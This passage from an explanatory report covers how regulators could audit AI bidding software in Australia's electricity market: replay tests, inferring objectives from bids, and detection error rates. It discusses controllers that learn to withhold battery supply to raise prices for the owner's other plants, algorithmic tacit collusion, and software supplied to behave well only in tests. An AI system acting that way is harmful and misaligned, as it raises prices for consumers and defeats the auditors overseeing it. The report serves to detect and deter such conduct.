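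If the software's offers followed this pattern, the auditor could conclude that it held the battery back because doing so raised the price for the owner's other plants. The last replay also helps to rule out an innocent explanation, which is that a cautious owner might hold the battery back in case one of its plants fails. That would also make the offer depend on the portfolio, but the software should still hold the battery back when the price is fixed, because the battery's value as insurance doesn't come from its effect on the price.

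Before changing anything, the auditor should replay the evening with the owner's real assets and check that the software reproduces the bid actually sent. If it doesn't, the company may have supplied the wrong version or incomplete records, or a trader may have overridden the software. This check also makes it harder to supply a program that behaves well only in tests.

Some controllers respond differently each time, so one replay isn't enough. Suppose the software holds in 70% of replays with the other plants and in 50% without them. With 20 replays of each, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, but with 200 of each it almost never would.

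The test can also miss withholding. A network trained to maximise the profit of a company's whole portfolio may have learned to hold the battery back without receiving any information about the other plants. Changing the list of assets would then have no effect, even though the strategy exists only because of those plants. The auditor would have to retrain a copy with a reward that covers only the battery. That takes time, and two training runs can produce different strategies even with the same reward.

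A clear result applies only to the version and conditions tested. It wouldn't prove that the owner had broken the law, since economic withholding isn't necessarily illegal in Australia. It also wouldn't show that anyone intended the controller's behaviour, though it would make ignorance harder to claim later. The test can't establish tacit collusion, because that depends on how competitors' programs respond to each other over time. The three collusion tests described earlier required control of every company's software.

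### Working backwards from the bids

An auditor without access to the software can try to infer its objective from its bids. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for an objective that would make the observed actions the best ones. For the battery, a simple version might assume that the software maximises:

battery's profit + θ × other plants' profit

The auditor has to estimate θ, the weight on the other plants. In the replay example, holding costs the battery $2,000 and earns the other plants $30,000, so if the battery holds, θ must be above about 0.07. If the battery discharges on another evening, when holding would cost it $15,000 and earn the other plants $30,000, θ must be below 0.5. More evenings would narrow the range. An estimate of 0.3 could mean that the owner had sold 70% of the other plants' output in advance, which the auditor could check against its contracts. Statistical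 versions allow for mistakes by assuming that the software usually, but not always, makes the better choice.

However, different objectives can lead to the same bids. If the software had forecast a price of $130 for the next hour instead of $100, even a battery-only controller would have held on the first evening. The method therefore works much better with the logs that the AER wants owners to keep.

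Researchers can measure the accuracy of such a method in a simulator, where they choose θ themselves. In a working market, outsiders don't know the true objective, so a model that predicts bids well may still be wrong about the objective behind them. The German study by Xu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing whether units' conduct followed the gain from withholding, but an average pattern across 40 units can't establish what a particular unit was doing on a given evening.

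AEMC staff describe the methods for detecting algorithmic collusion as limited and still emerging. The methods need a lot of data and can detect collusion only after it has happened. Some use only market data and treat a learning program's occasional changes of strategy as small experiments. They are less useful for a product that forecasts and optimises, because it doesn't have to experiment to work. Another method retrains the algorithm to see whether the suspicious behaviour returns, but the staff quote Courthoud's objection that authorities can't ask companies to reset their algorithms just to check for collusion. A regulator could avoid this problem by retraining a copy, at some expense.

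The AEMC staff give no error rates for these methods, and even a fairly accurate one would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of the Australian market's 420 generating units raised prices by withholding, and a statistical test caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 18 units correctly and 20 wrongly. The results would help a regulator decide whom to ask for records, but they would be a poor basis for fines because more than half of the flags would be wrong.

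European regulators already use software to narrow down what they investigate. ACER collects more than 80 million transaction records a day, and in the year to March 2026 it notified national regulators of 25 instances of suspicious behaviour. In August it announced that it was adapting its surveillance to algorithmic trading, and it devoted part of its next quarterly report to the subject (ACER, 2026). At a workshop that June, 73% of the 70 people who voted agreed that algorithmic trading requires more automated surveillance, including the use of AI (ACER, 2026).

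### Whether auditing is worth the cost

AEMC staff describe a "trilemma" for policymakers: waiting for algorithmic collusion is unacceptable, detecting it may be too expensive, and banning AI or pricing algorithms would sacrifice their benefits. Monitoring could also discourage innovation if companies feared punishment for an unexpected result.

This problem is hardest for collusion. By contrast, an audit of one owner's objective needs only that owner's software and records, and a regulator could confine it to companies that gain from high prices when they face little competition. The staff also suggest a cheaper first step of making owners state in each bid whether they used AI or an auto-bidder. This would give Australia a simpler version of Europe's algorithm codes.

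An expert panel chaired by Tim Nelson reviewed Australia's wholesale market, and its August 2025 draft report proposed better regulation of excessive rebidding and algorithmic bidding, according to the law firm Mallesons (2025). RenewEconomy reported that the panel wanted the market bodies and the ACCC to develop rule changes together, so that automated bids would help form efficient prices without distorting forecasts. The final report, released on 16 December 2025, made only small changes to the draft's overall package, according to Mallesons' *NEM Review final report released*.

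Energy ministers, except Queensland's, agreed in principle to the panel's core recommendations. The examples in their statement concern new investment, contract trading and the visibility of consumers who respond to prices. WattClarity's *Final Nelson Review report and ministerial communique released* (2025) reproduces the passage, which doesn't mention algorithmic bidding.

The industry has doubts about a special investigation. The Clean Energy Council (2025), which represents renewable energy companies, was unconvinced that the ACCC needed to review bidding algorithms yet, but wanted the AER to be able to assess problems with rebidding. Fluence argues that today's bidding systems, including Mosaic, differ fundamentally from the pricing algorithms in the AEMC staff paper. It wants regulators to identify specific risks and show that existing rules can't deal with them.

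Fluence's distinction is a good reason not to assume that its software learns to collude. But even without learning from rivals, an ordinary optimiser can calculate when withholding supply would be profitable for a portfolio. Replaying a sample of evenings when supply was tight would show whether a particular product withholds supply in this way, and suppliers and their customers already have the software to run the test.
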